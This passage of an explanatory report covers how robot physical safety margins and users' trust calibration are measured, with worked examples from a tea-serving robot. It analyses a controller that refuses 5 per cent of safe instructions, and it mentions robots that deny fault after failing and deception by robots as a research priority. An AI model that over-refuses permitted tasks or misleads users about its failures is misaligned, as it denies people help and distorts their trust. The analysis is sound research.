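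The measurements also apply to one use of the robot rather than to the robot itself. The same arm might pass with a foam pad and fail with a screwdriver. Zanella and colleagues warn that people may think robots sold as collaborative are safe by design and so fail to control the remaining hazards. The 2025 edition addresses this by treating only applications, not robots, as collaborative.

### The safety margin

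A pass or fail hides how close a robot came to the limit. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a margin that shows this:

margin = 1 − (measured force / permitted force)

The margin is positive when the robot stays within the limit and negative when it exceeds it. With an illustrative limit of 140 newtons, a force of 105 newtons gives a margin of +0.25, and a force of 154 newtons gives −0.10.

The margin depends as much on the limit as on the force. Using ISO's figures, and doubling the clamping limit for a brief knock, similar forces give very different results:

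| Contact | Force | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand trapped against a table | 105 N | 140 N | +0.25 |
| Hand trapped against a table | 154 N | 140 N | −0.10 |
| Brief knock to a free hand | 154 N | 280 N | +0.45 |
| Pressure against the face | 105 N | 65 N | −0.62 |

Pagliarani and colleagues define similar margins for pressure, energy and other quantities, and a robot can pass on one and fail on another. Suppose an arm presses on someone's chest with 105 newtons through an edge of 0.7 square centimetres. The force margin is +0.25. But the pressure is 150 newtons per square centimetre, and the limit is 120, half of what Svarny and colleagues used for a brief impact, so the pressure margin is −0.25. Only the smallest margin at any point in the movement matters, because a gentle handover does not make up for a hard knock at the end.

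A robot also needs to predict its margin before it moves, without knowing exactly what the person will do. In Pagliarani and colleagues' method, the designers choose a small fraction, α. For each action, the robot then estimates a cautious lower bound that the smallest margin should fall below in no more than that fraction of cases. The robot may take an action only if this bound is above zero. If no action qualifies, it must use a fallback the designers have defined, such as backing away slowly.

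In an invented example, α is 5 per cent, and the tea robot simulates a slow handover 1,000 times, varying the woman's movements slightly each time. It takes the smallest margin from each simulation and sorts them. The 50th lowest is +0.08, so the robot can go ahead. A faster handover has a better average margin, but the woman sometimes reaches out early, so its 50th lowest is −0.05 and the robot must reject it.

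Testers must then compare the bound with the actual margins. If the margin falls below the bound in 60 of 400 real handovers, when this should have happened in about 20 at most, the robot's predictions were overconfident. But a robot can pass this check by predicting bounds so low that it hardly ever moves. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the typical gap between the bound and the actual margin, and how often the robot uses its fallback.

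Even with a positive bound, an α of 5 per cent allows the robot to exceed the force limit in up to one handover in 20. If the woman drinks five cups a day, that could happen once every four days. Designers would need a far smaller α for any contact that could break a bone, and far more trials to confirm that the robot meets it.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose two measurements of a robot's recovery after it exceeds a limit: the lowest margin during recovery, and the time until the margin becomes positive again and stays positive. Suppose a gripper squeezes the woman's finger with 154 newtons. As it opens, it twists and briefly presses with 168, then lets go after 0.4 seconds. The lowest margin during recovery is −0.20 and the recovery time is 0.4 seconds. Testers separately report any trials in which the robot never recovers, because otherwise nine releases in 0.4 seconds and one permanently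 trapped finger might appear as an average of 0.4 seconds.

Stopping a robot does not always make the people around it safe. An arm that freezes while pressing someone against a wall keeps pressing, and a humanoid that cuts its power may fall on someone. The robot's fallback response has to suit the hazard, so testers need to try it under the conditions in which the robot would use it.

### Why learned controllers strain these tests

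A conventional factory arm repeats a programmed path, so a tester can find the most dangerous points on that path and measure them. Many newer robots use controllers that learned from examples or trial and error, and these robots may move differently each time, depending on what their cameras show. A tester who has watched 50 handovers therefore knows little about the 51st if the light has changed or the person is wearing gloves.

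Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99 per cent of them still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, such as a cup set down slightly crooked, but if even one in 100 could injure someone, the robot makes one dangerous mistake a day. By comparison, a safety function at performance level d would fail dangerously less than once in a century of continuous operation.

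Testing alone can hardly show that a robot's dangerous mistakes are very rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller makes fewer than one dangerous mistake per million movements, a tester would need to observe about three million movements without one. At 10,000 movements a day, this would take 300 days. If the maker then updated the controller, the old results might no longer apply.

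Training can reduce the number of dangerous actions. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites work on controllers that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Penalising unsafe actions during training cut the total score for safety violations by 83.6 per cent, and the robots became slightly better at their tasks. That is a large improvement, but about a sixth of the score remained, far from what safety engineers expect of an emergency stop.

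Developers therefore tend to put a simpler safety layer between the learned controller and the motors. It enforces fixed limits on speed and force and keeps the robot out of certain areas, whatever the controller commands. Engineers can test this layer in the usual way, without having to predict everything the controller might do. This seems the most promising approach to preventing injuries from contact, but Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a layer that acts only when the robot reaches a limit may intervene abruptly or find that no safe movement is left. They recommend that the controller also account for safety from the start.

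Methods for measuring the physical safety of humanoids are still incomplete. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* argues that established methods can assess its robot's sensors and external safety controller. It does not claim certification for the whole robot, because nobody has certified how the robot reacts and comes to a stop. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety, most of which concerned physical safety, and found that standards lagged behind the technology.

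### Dangerous instructions

Limiting a robot's force does not prevent some hazards. Rachman and colleagues illustrate their article with a care-home resident who asks a robot to run her a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot could fill the bath with scalding water without touching her. It could also put a hot pan within a toddler's reach, or mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. An AI-driven robot that accepts instructions in ordinary language needs to recognise such dangers, and testers have to check this separately from its force limits.

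A physical safety benchmark gives the robot's controller a mix of safe and hazardous instructions, often with pictures of the room, and records which ones it refuses or changes. The pictures matter because a normally safe instruction, such as "put the pan in the cupboard", is hazardous if the pan is on fire. Testers can run the benchmark in simulation, so nobody has to be near the robot. A controller that describes a hazard correctly may still act unsafely, so a high score on written questions is weak evidence that a robot will act safely in a kitchen.

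The score should also include refusals of safe instructions. Suppose a controller refuses 90 per cent of hazardous instructions and 5 per cent of safe ones, and one instruction in 1,000 is hazardous. Over 10,000 instructions, it refuses nine of the ten hazardous ones and about 500 safe ones. The owner would soon learn to override the refusals, as with false alarms from the tea robot's temperature sensor. The controller would then probably prevent a smaller share of hazards in the home than the 90 per cent it catches on the benchmark.

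### How safe people feel

A robot can stay within every safety limit and still frighten people. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that moves a sharp tool very fast beside a worker, who would be under constant stress even if the robot could never injure him. Conversely, Pagliarani and colleagues note that people often see soft robots as gentle and safe, although softness does not guarantee that the robot limits its force.

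Researchers usually measure perceived safety by asking users about it. One widely used questionnaire, Godspeed, defines it as how much danger users perceive and how comfortable they feel during the interaction. Researchers also record physical signs of stress, such as heart rate, and analyse people's faces on video.

Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, tried all three with 27 young adults who played a quiz game with a robot. Each participant experienced a baseline condition and four others in which the robot's behaviour was meant to cause discomfort, distrust, a loss of control or a weaker feeling of safety. Whether participants met the faulty robot at the beginning or the end made no difference to how safe they felt. People who felt more comfortable, more in control and more trusting also felt safer. Men felt safer than women, and people who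 scored low on neuroticism felt safer than others.

The researchers then tested whether a computer could predict the participants' safety ratings from the recordings. Physiological signals worked better than facial expressions. Such predictions could help a robot detect that someone is uneasy without stopping to ask, but they are no more objective than the questionnaire, because the computer learned from the participants' own ratings. An older experiment that the paper cites found no relationship between heart rate and people's sense of security.

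Perceived safety is worth measuring because frightened people avoid robots that could help them, and a startled person may cause an accident herself, such as spilling tea. But ratings of perceived safety can't replace force sensor measurements. A quiz robot poses little physical danger, so differences in how safe people felt with it provide almost no evidence about injuries.

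## How trust calibration is measured

Any measure of trust calibration compares what the robot can do with what the user believes or does. For example, researchers can use a sensor to record how hard a robot's gripper squeezes, but they also need to know how hard the user thinks it squeezes.

In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues distinguish a robot's proficiency from how well a person understands it, and they list separate metrics for that understanding. They define proficiency by how likely the robot is to accomplish a task, and how fully, within a time limit, across a range of surroundings and relative to the standards of the setting. For the tea robot, testers would have to state a spill rate for a given cup, floor and time limit before anyone could say whether the woman's expectations were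 right.

A trust score alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose a user rates her trust in a drink-serving robot at six out of seven. That may be about right if the robot spills one cup in 10,000, but it is far too high if the robot spills one in five. Similarly, if an explanation from the robot raises her score from four to six, her calibration may have improved or worsened.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers, selected from more than 1,000, with experiments that tried to calibrate people's trust. Each study had to measure trust, define or vary what the system could do, and compare the two. This excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation. Only two of the 96 papers concerned medicine. The researchers noticed that many healthcare papers tried to increase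 trust regardless of what the system could do.

### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 measures of trust, 16 of which rely on self-reports. The most commonly used published questionnaire is one that Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000 for automation in general. Participants rate 12 statements, some about trust, such as whether the system is reliable, and some about distrust, such as whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 on a seven-point scale becomes a 6, and then average all 12. The resulting score, such as 5.4 out of 7, can't be subtracted from a robot's spill rate because the two use different scales.

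Later questionnaires are designed for robots. Schaefer's, from 2016, has 40 questions and a shorter version with 14. It asks people to estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will behave in a certain way or have a certain quality. The total averages answers about quite different qualities, so it is hard to compare with a test result. A score of 80 doesn't mean that the user expects the robot to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire covers moral trust as well as trust in the robot's performance, and lets people skip any of its 16 questions that don't suit the robot, such as rating the sincerity of a factory arm.

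Researchers most often write their own questions, and many use just one, such as how much the participant trusts the robot. A single question is quick enough to repeat during a task, but researchers rarely check that their questions measure what they intend, and using different questions makes studies hard to compare. Adapting an established questionnaire can cause the same problem. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated survey by altering parts of it.

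Even an unaltered questionnaire may not measure trust as its creators define it. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) scores one questionnaire at 62 per cent against guidelines for building such scales. The questionnaire's creators define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but the database's reviewers judged that the questions don't measure this.

Because questionnaire scores and test results have no common unit, researchers usually compare groups. If people rate their trust at 6 for a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and at 5 for one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, researchers conclude that trust follows capability. Wischnewski and colleagues found this method in more studies than any other, and point out that it is only relative. People who trust the more capable robot more may still overtrust both.

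Some researchers vary the robot's reliability over several levels and calculate how strongly each person's trust correlates with it. A high correlation does not show that trust changes by the right amount. Merritt and colleagues, who used this approach, acknowledged that people whose trust changes a great deal may be overreacting.

### Estimates of what the robot can do

A researcher can avoid the problem of units by asking the user to estimate something that a tester can also measure. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest the robot's success rate, how far it can sense, and how much contact it tolerates. The measure of calibration is then a subtraction:

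error = user's estimate − measured value

If the user expects the robot to succeed 95 per cent of the time and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, her error is +15 percentage points.

A negative error can indicate overtrust. Suppose a researcher asks the woman to press on a sensor as hard as she expects the gripper to squeeze, since few people can estimate a force in newtons. She presses with 40 newtons, and the gripper, measured in the same way as for its safety margin, squeezes with 60. Her error is −20 newtons, which suggests overtrust because she expected the robot to be gentler than it is.

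Measuring errors in trust in percentage points can also make a dangerous mistake look small. If a robot spills one cup in 200 and its user believes it spills one in 2,000, her estimate of its success rate is off by less than half a percentage point, but she underestimates the chance of a spill tenfold. For rare failures, a ratio of failure rates is more informative than a difference between success rates.

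The robot's measured success rate may be wrong too. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, or 90 per cent, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 70 and 97 per cent. A user who expects 75 per cent would seem to underestimate the robot by 15 points, but she might be right. Researchers therefore need to test the robot thoroughly before they conclude that the user has misjudged it.

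### Resolution and specificity

Suppose a robot handles equal numbers of opaque and glass cups. It picks up the opaque ones successfully 90 per cent of the time and the glass ones, which its cameras have trouble seeing, 60 per cent of the time. A user expects it to succeed 75 per cent of the time with each type. She underestimates it by 15 points with opaque cups and overestimates it by 15 points with glass ones, so her average error is zero, and a researcher who reported only that average would call her perfectly calibrated.

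She lacks resolution, which is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability. One simple way to measure it is to divide the difference she expects between the cups by the actual difference of 30 points. The table compares her with two other imaginary users.

| User's estimates (opaque, glass) | Error, opaque | Error, glass | Average error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75% | −15 | +15 | 0 | 0 |
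| 85%, 65% | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 100%, 70% | +10 | +10 | +10 | 1 |

The user who expects 100 and 70 per cent has perfect resolution by this measure, but overtrusts the robot with every cup. Resolution and average error therefore measure different faults, so a researcher needs both.

The errors also affect what the user does. Suppose a user should keep her hands clear and watch whenever the robot's chance of failure is above 30 per cent. The user who expects 75 per cent success thinks the chance of failure is 25 per cent, so she watches neither kind of cup. This is sensible for the opaque cups, which the robot drops 10 per cent of the time, but a mistake for the glass ones, which it drops 40 per cent of the time and which can cut her.

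Pagliarani and colleagues ask researchers to report overestimation and underestimation separately, because the two errors have different consequences and remedies. A user who overestimates the robot's ability with glass needs to see it fail, and one who underestimates its ability with opaque cups needs to see it succeed. Errors can also cancel out when averaged over users, as when one user expects a 95 per cent success rate and another expects 55 per cent from a robot that succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

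An average can even mislead about whether a user trusts the robot too much or too little. If nine cups in ten are opaque, the user who expects 75 per cent has an average error of −12 points. She seems to undertrust the robot and to need encouragement, although she still overtrusts it with the cups most likely to hurt her.

Specificity is whether a user trusts the right function, in the right mode and at the right moment. In Pagliarani and colleagues' example, a user with poor specificity sees a robot grasp things reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely. Researchers therefore have to ask users about each function separately. If the robot grasps opaque cups 90 per cent of the time but completes only 70 per cent of its handovers without a spill, a user who expects 90 per cent from both is right about grasping but overestimates handovers by 20 percentage points. A general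 question about how well the robot handles cups would not reveal this error. Pagliarani and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the robot, which has to make such differences visible before users can learn them.

### Bets on the robot

People can estimate carelessly when a wrong answer costs them nothing. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) put money at stake in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from one to five. The researchers scored bets on the robot as positive and bets on the coin as negative, so scores ran from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

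Each of the 11 groups saw a different first video. In some videos, the robot failed in one of five ways. In others, it failed in one of those ways and then put the bottle in the bin, or it succeeded at once. The table shows the average change in score after the first video.

| What the robot did | Change if it only failed | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
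| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | | +1.31 |

Physical failures seemed to damage trust the most, while choosing the wrong object did less. One participant who saw the robot put the stapler in the bin wrote that it was evidently capable but might not pick the right item. However, the evidence for a difference between the five failures is weak, because the result (p = 0.034) no longer met the researchers' threshold of 0.05 after they corrected for multiple tests (q = 0.068). The flask is also a special case, because 42 per cent of those who saw it thrown away thought the robot had succeeded. They may have missed the mistake rather than forgiven it.

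When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the researchers found no sign that the earlier failure mattered. This is reasonable for a bottle, but a robot that drops a cup of hot tea can scald someone even if it delivers the next cup perfectly. The participants bet on whether the robot would complete its task, and someone can be confident that it will while expecting it to hurt people along the way.

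All participants then watched two more successful attempts. By the end, 95 per cent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least three. Those who had first seen an uncorrected failure still scored lower, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else. Their lower scores may be sensible, since they had seen the robot fail outright in one of three attempts.

The study measures how reliable the robot seemed, but it can't show whether participants' trust was well calibrated. A person remotely controlled the arm in each video, so there was no true success rate to compare with the bets. Participants also knew their pay depended on what the researchers counted as success, which might have differed from their own view. However, only 6 per cent labelled an outcome differently.

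Bets have a more general limitation, because choosing the robot over a fair coin shows only that someone thinks it will succeed at least half the time. The confidence rating adds detail, but it is again a self-report. A researcher could narrow the range by offering lotteries with better odds. Someone who prefers the robot to an 80 per cent lottery, but not to a 90 per cent one, probably expects a success rate between the two. This would be hard to do with a robot that spills one cup in 200, because few people have a clear preference between a 99 per cent lottery and a 99.5 per cent one. The possible loss of $2 also poorly represents the risk of being scalded.

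### What users do

Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour. In studies Rezaei Khavas reviewed, they counted how often people took over the robot's task or followed its advice, or recorded whether people chose the robot for the next task or how their ordinary behaviour changed around it. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses finer signals from people working beside a robot arm, such as how soon they respond to its movements and how closely their hand speed matches the arm's. A slow response may indicate doubt, but the person may also be tired or waiting for a better moment.

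For robots that can injure people, Pagliarani and colleagues propose counting interventions and overrides, unnecessary avoidance, and protective withdrawal, such as pulling a hand away. The rate of these behaviors alone shows as little about calibration as a trust score does. Suppose 10 of 100 handovers would go wrong, and two users each stop the robot 17 times. One stops 8 of the 10 dangerous handovers and 9 of the 90 safe ones. The other presses the button at random and stops about 2 of the dangerous ones. Their intervention rates are the same, but only the first user is responding to what the robot can do.

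To tell these users apart, researchers have to know which handovers would have gone wrong, but an intervention prevents them from finding out. They can avoid this problem by deciding in advance when the robot will fail or by running the task in simulation.

Another approach is to work out the best possible behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that included a measure of this kind. In their example, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They knew that both speed and accuracy counted. The researchers could use the aid's reliability to calculate how many images a participant should leave to it. Leaving 18 would then count as overtrust and leaving 10 as undertrust. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that someone might also leave more images to the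 aid just to save effort.

A similar calculation is possible for the online hospital game in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025). Players decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it themselves. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it alone earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). To get the most points, players should have steered every time. Sending the robot alone would have earned more on average only if it had succeeded more than about 87 per cent of the time.

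By that standard, anyone who kept sending the robot relied on it too much. However, participants earned a flat $12 and steering took some effort, so they may have thought it worthwhile to give up a few points to avoid that effort. The accuracy of the standard of ideal behaviour depends on how well the researchers understand what people want.

### Trust over time

A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one number for a period in which trust may have risen and fallen several times. Desai and colleagues instead had people indicate during a task whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues note that this hardly interrupts the task. But each answer is relative to the one before, so the answers don't show how much people trusted the robot at the start.

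Desai's group summarised each session by the area under the curve of trust against time. This distinguishes a user who trusted the robot throughout from one who came to trust it in the last minute, although both might give the same rating at the end. But steady, moderate trust can produce the same area as high trust that collapsed halfway through. Someone evaluating a dangerous robot needs to compare the curve itself with a record of when the robot was reliable.

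Researchers have also built models that estimate trust without asking. One of them, OPTIMo, continually updates its estimate of a person's trust from the robot's performance, its failures and the person's interventions. Mangalindan and colleagues use a simpler model, in which trust is either high or low and nobody can observe it directly. They estimated how likely it was to change after each delivery from the choices of 16 people. If p is the probability that a person's trust is high now, the probability after the next delivery is:

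p′ = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Here a is the chance that high trust stays high, and b is the chance that low trust becomes high. Both depend on what has just happened:

| Event | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot fails and briefly explains why | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot fails and explains at length | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Robot fails, apologises and promises to improve | 0.67 | 0.04 |
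| Robot fails and denies that it was at fault | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person steers the robot instead | 0.14 | 0 |

The researchers estimated that p started at 0.06. One success raises it to 0.06 + 0.21 × 0.94, or about 0.26, and ten successes in a row raise it to 0.91. If the robot then fails and gives a short explanation, p drops to 0.83 × 0.91, or about 0.76. It takes five more successes to get back above 0.91.

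*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) credits a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues with finding that failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model, the ratio depends on how much the person already trusts the robot. When trust is high (p = 0.9), a success adds about 0.02 and a briefly explained failure removes about 0.15. When trust is low (p = 0.3), a success adds about 0.15 and a failure removes about 0.05, because the person has little trust left to lose.

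The model also reproduces the self-reinforcing undertrust that Pagliarani and colleagues describe. Whenever the person steers, b is zero, so low trust can't recover.

The value p is the chance that a person's trust is high, not the success rate she expects, so it does not measure calibration. If she always sends the robot and it briefly explains each failure, p settles at an average of about 0.79. This is close to the robot's success rate of 0.75, but the similarity does not show that her trust is calibrated. When people's trust was high, they sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91 per cent of the complicated ones, although they would have earned more points by steering.

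Researchers reported that the model's estimates matched the trust ratings participants gave after every delivery. This is encouraging, but 16 people playing an online game are a small sample for estimating so many probabilities. A single choice is also weak evidence of a person's trust, because people with low trust still sent the robot on about half of the simple deliveries. If half of all users have high trust, a user who sends the robot on one simple delivery has only about a 66 per cent chance of having high trust.

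### Disputes about the measures

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) measured trust with Schaefer's scale, which includes a question about the percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and with an industrial scale, on which people report, for example, whether the robot's movement made them uneasy. A robot that lurches but never drops anything could score well on the first and badly on the second. Participants' answers to the industrial scale were very consistent, but that consistency can't show whether the scale measures trust or comfort.

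Researchers can address much of this by choosing questions that suit their purpose. If they want to know whether users overestimate a robot's reliability, they can ask about reliability. Questions about unease are closer to perceived safety. Researchers can also report different kinds of trust separately. Wischnewski and colleagues found that few studies do this, although two that did found that the same intervention affected some kinds of trust differently from others.

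People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour, which makes trust calibration harder to measure. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, people in Maha Salem's home experiment carried out a faulty robot's odd requests even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. Rezaei Khavas writes that participants may also shape their answers to please the researchers. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports that the gap between stated trust and behaviour can depend on how people interact with a system and how researchers present the risk, so researchers cannot measure the gap once and apply the same correction everywhere.

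Pagliarani and colleagues conclude that researchers should favour evidence from behaviour. This seems right for predicting injuries, because a hand under the gripper is in danger whatever the user believes. But behaviour is a less direct measure of trust, because researchers have to decide which actions count as trusting and then show that those actions reflect trust. Beliefs also matter for choosing a remedy, because better information helps only users who are mistaken about the robot. Researchers can identify those users by recording estimates and behaviour in the same session, as Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend.

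Short studies can miss the complacency that grows when nothing goes wrong. With a robot that spills one cup in 200, about 90 per cent of users would see no spill in a session of 20 handovers, and a single session is too short for them to get bored with watching. The effect of novelty can also take weeks to wear off. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers. But longer use may still not include the situations that teach people about a machine's limits. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on automated driving, Walker, Forster and colleagues argue that experience is vital to calibration but can't be measured by distance travelled alone.

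Researchers could study people for longer. Staging harmless failures would speed up these studies, but frequent failures would keep users alert and hide the complacency researchers want to find. It may be better to record how often people look at the robot during ordinary handovers. If a user watches 90 per cent of handovers in her first week and 40 per cent in her eighth, researchers can see that she has become less vigilant without waiting for the robot to spill something. They would also have to retest the robot as its parts wear and its software changes.

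There is no agreed standard for how well calibrated users' trust should be, even when it is measured well. A force margin below zero means a robot has exceeded its force limit, but trust has no comparable threshold. Pagliarani and colleagues propose measures of the gap between what users expect of a robot and what it can do, but they do not set a pass mark. They also advise against combining these measures with the safety measures into a single trustworthiness score.

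One way to set a standard would be to count the users whose mistaken beliefs lead them to the wrong decision. Suppose that watching a robot is worthwhile if it spills more than one cup in 1,000, and that it actually spills one in 200. If 30 out of 100 users believe it spills fewer than one in 1,000, those 30 have a reason to stop watching when they shouldn't. The other 70 may be wrong about the exact rate, but not in a way that puts them in danger. Someone would still have to decide how many such mistaken users to accept, and a hospital might accept fewer than the robot's maker would.

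## How the two tests entered research practice, standards and law

No standard gives hospitals a limit on how many users may trust a robot too much or too little, partly because safety and trust calibration have different histories. Safety rules for robots grew out of laws on dangerous machinery, while many researchers first became interested in trust because they wanted people to accept robots.

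### Collisions and trust in 2006

In 2006, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues proposed a shared set of measures in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, because research groups that used their own measures could not compare results. They divided the work of mobile robots into navigation, perception, management (coordinating people and robots), manipulation and social tasks, and listed measures for each.

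The list covers collisions mainly under manipulation. Researchers would count how often a robot arm hit something by accident and note whether the contact was glancing, hard or soft, since this indicated how accurately the operator had positioned the arm. The list has no general heading for injuries to people, so knocking over a cup and knocking over a nurse would each count as one contact error. Pedestrians appear under navigation, with stairs, culverts and trees, as nearby hazards that a robot has to know about.

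This probably reflects the robots of the time. In many of the examples, an operator steers a distant machine through rubble or over rough ground, so it can hardly hurt them.

Steinfeld and colleagues listed trust under social tasks, with engagement, persuasiveness and compliance. They had a good reason to include it, citing Lee and See's argument that trust influences how much people rely on imperfect automation. But they set no target for it, and a reader who saw it next to persuasiveness might easily conclude that more trust was better.

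Some of the other measures that Steinfeld and colleagues proposed came closer to testing calibration. They suggested staging events that a robot could not handle without help, then checking whether the person and the robot switched to a suitable level of autonomy. They also recommended measuring neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and its operator checks on it only every fifteen, the operator relies on it too much. However, the researchers used neglect tolerance to measure the robot's independence, and did not propose comparing it with how long operators actually ignored the robot.

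### Safety and the feeling of safety

A year later, Feil-Seifer, Skinner and Matarić made safety a separate benchmark in *Benchmarks for Evaluating Socially Assistive Robotics* (2007). Their robots coached and encouraged people, for example during rehabilitation exercises, and the users were in the same room and often frail. The benchmark covered both how safe the robot was and how safe it could make its user's life. An evaluator could therefore credit the tea robot with preventing scalds from the kettle.

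In 2009, Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaires, which measure how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent a robot seems, and how safe people feel with it. For perceived safety, people rate themselves on five-point scales from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. All three scales measure the person's own state, so a calm user of a dangerous robot gets the same score as a calm user of a harmless one. The questionnaires do not cover trust, so researchers who wanted to measure it had to use other instruments.

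### From raising trust to matching it

In *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI* (2015), Salem and Dautenhahn wrote that many researchers were looking for what promotes trust and perceived safety, so that they could make assistive robots more acceptable and persuasive in homes and hospitals. They warned that relying on a robot too much or too little could be dangerous, and that ethical concerns made both trust and perceived safety hard to study.

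In the same year, Salem's home experiment found that people carried out a faulty robot's odd requests, and a year later people in the staged fire followed a robot that had got lost. Aroyo and colleagues point out that the concept of overtrust in automation dates from the 1990s, but that HRI researchers took it up much later. Lee and See had argued for calibration in 2004, in the paper that Steinfeld and colleagues cited on trust. The experiments gave roboticists evidence that this older idea applied to their own machines.

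The change was slow, and in 2020 Sanneman and Shah still found researchers using trust as a measure of success for robots that explain themselves. One group had asked participants whether their trust increased during the study, and another had counted how many of the participants' decisions matched the robot's. A robot that persuaded people to follow bad advice would have scored well on both measures.

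Sanneman and Shah wanted robots' explanations to help people calibrate their trust. A factory arm's explanation might cover its purpose, how it decides what to move, and how often it succeeds, such as placing 90 per cent of items correctly. They also wanted robots to report their overall performance, such as the distance a car drives between failures, because no user will experience every situation in advance. To test the explanations, researchers would combine a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, and ideally both would match what the robot could do.

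Aroyo and colleagues' research agenda followed in 2021. It came out of their 2020 workshop, which had about 25 participants, and it sets six priorities:

- a definition of overtrust that different disciplines can share
- the effects of deception by robots
- people's tendency to attribute human qualities to machines
- the roles and responsibilities of everyone involved in a robot's use
- legal liability
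- education, so that users can recognise when they trust a machine too much

Aroyo and colleagues hold designers partly responsible for overtrust. A robot that seems to feel empathy can mislead people even if nobody meant it to, and they argue that designers should anticipate and counteract this. Their agenda helped make overtrust a subject of study, but none of its six priorities is a test that a robot would have to pass. They left open how an evaluator should decide whether a particular robot causes too much overtrust.

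Many healthcare researchers had still not made the change by 2023, as Wischnewski and colleagues noticed.

### Safety, intelligibility and expectations in one report

The most complete proposal so far came from Pagliarani and colleagues in October 2026. They proposed reporting, for a stated task and group of users, how well a robot limits physical risk, whether people can anticipate what it does, and whether their expectations match its abilities. Behavioural intelligibility, their term for how easily people can anticipate a robot, consists of predictability and legibility. A movement is predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early in the movement.

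Their measure of legibility is a weighted average. At each moment, P is the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's real goal after seeing the movement so far, and the weight w falls over time, so that an early correct guess counts for more:

legibility = sum of (w × P) / sum of w

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of tea to the woman's hand, but it could also appear to be heading for the table beside her hand. The data table gives invented figures for a direct path and for one that curves towards her early.

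| Moment | Weight | P, direct path | P, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Legibility | | 0.64 | 0.77 |

With the curved path, the woman can tell sooner that the cup is coming to her. But people who already know where the cup is going may find the curve odd, so the more legible path can be less predictable.

To measure predictability, researchers need a model of the movements people expect. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest asking people to demonstrate how they would move in the robot's place, then fitting a probability distribution to the demonstrations. A path's predictability is the average log probability of its steps under this distribution. Researchers lower the probability of movements during which people tend to stop or correct the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates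 are only proxies and want researchers to check them against how accurately people anticipate the robot and how often it surprises them.

The proposal calls for reporting these qualities together because improving one can make another worse. A softer arm may make gentler contact but be harder to control, and a more expressive robot may be easier to approach but lead people to expect too much of it. A maker who reported only the gentler contact would hide the loss of control. The proposal has not yet been tried as a whole. Its main example, a humanoid that hands a cup to a hospital patient, is an evaluation plan with no results.

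### The order of protective measures

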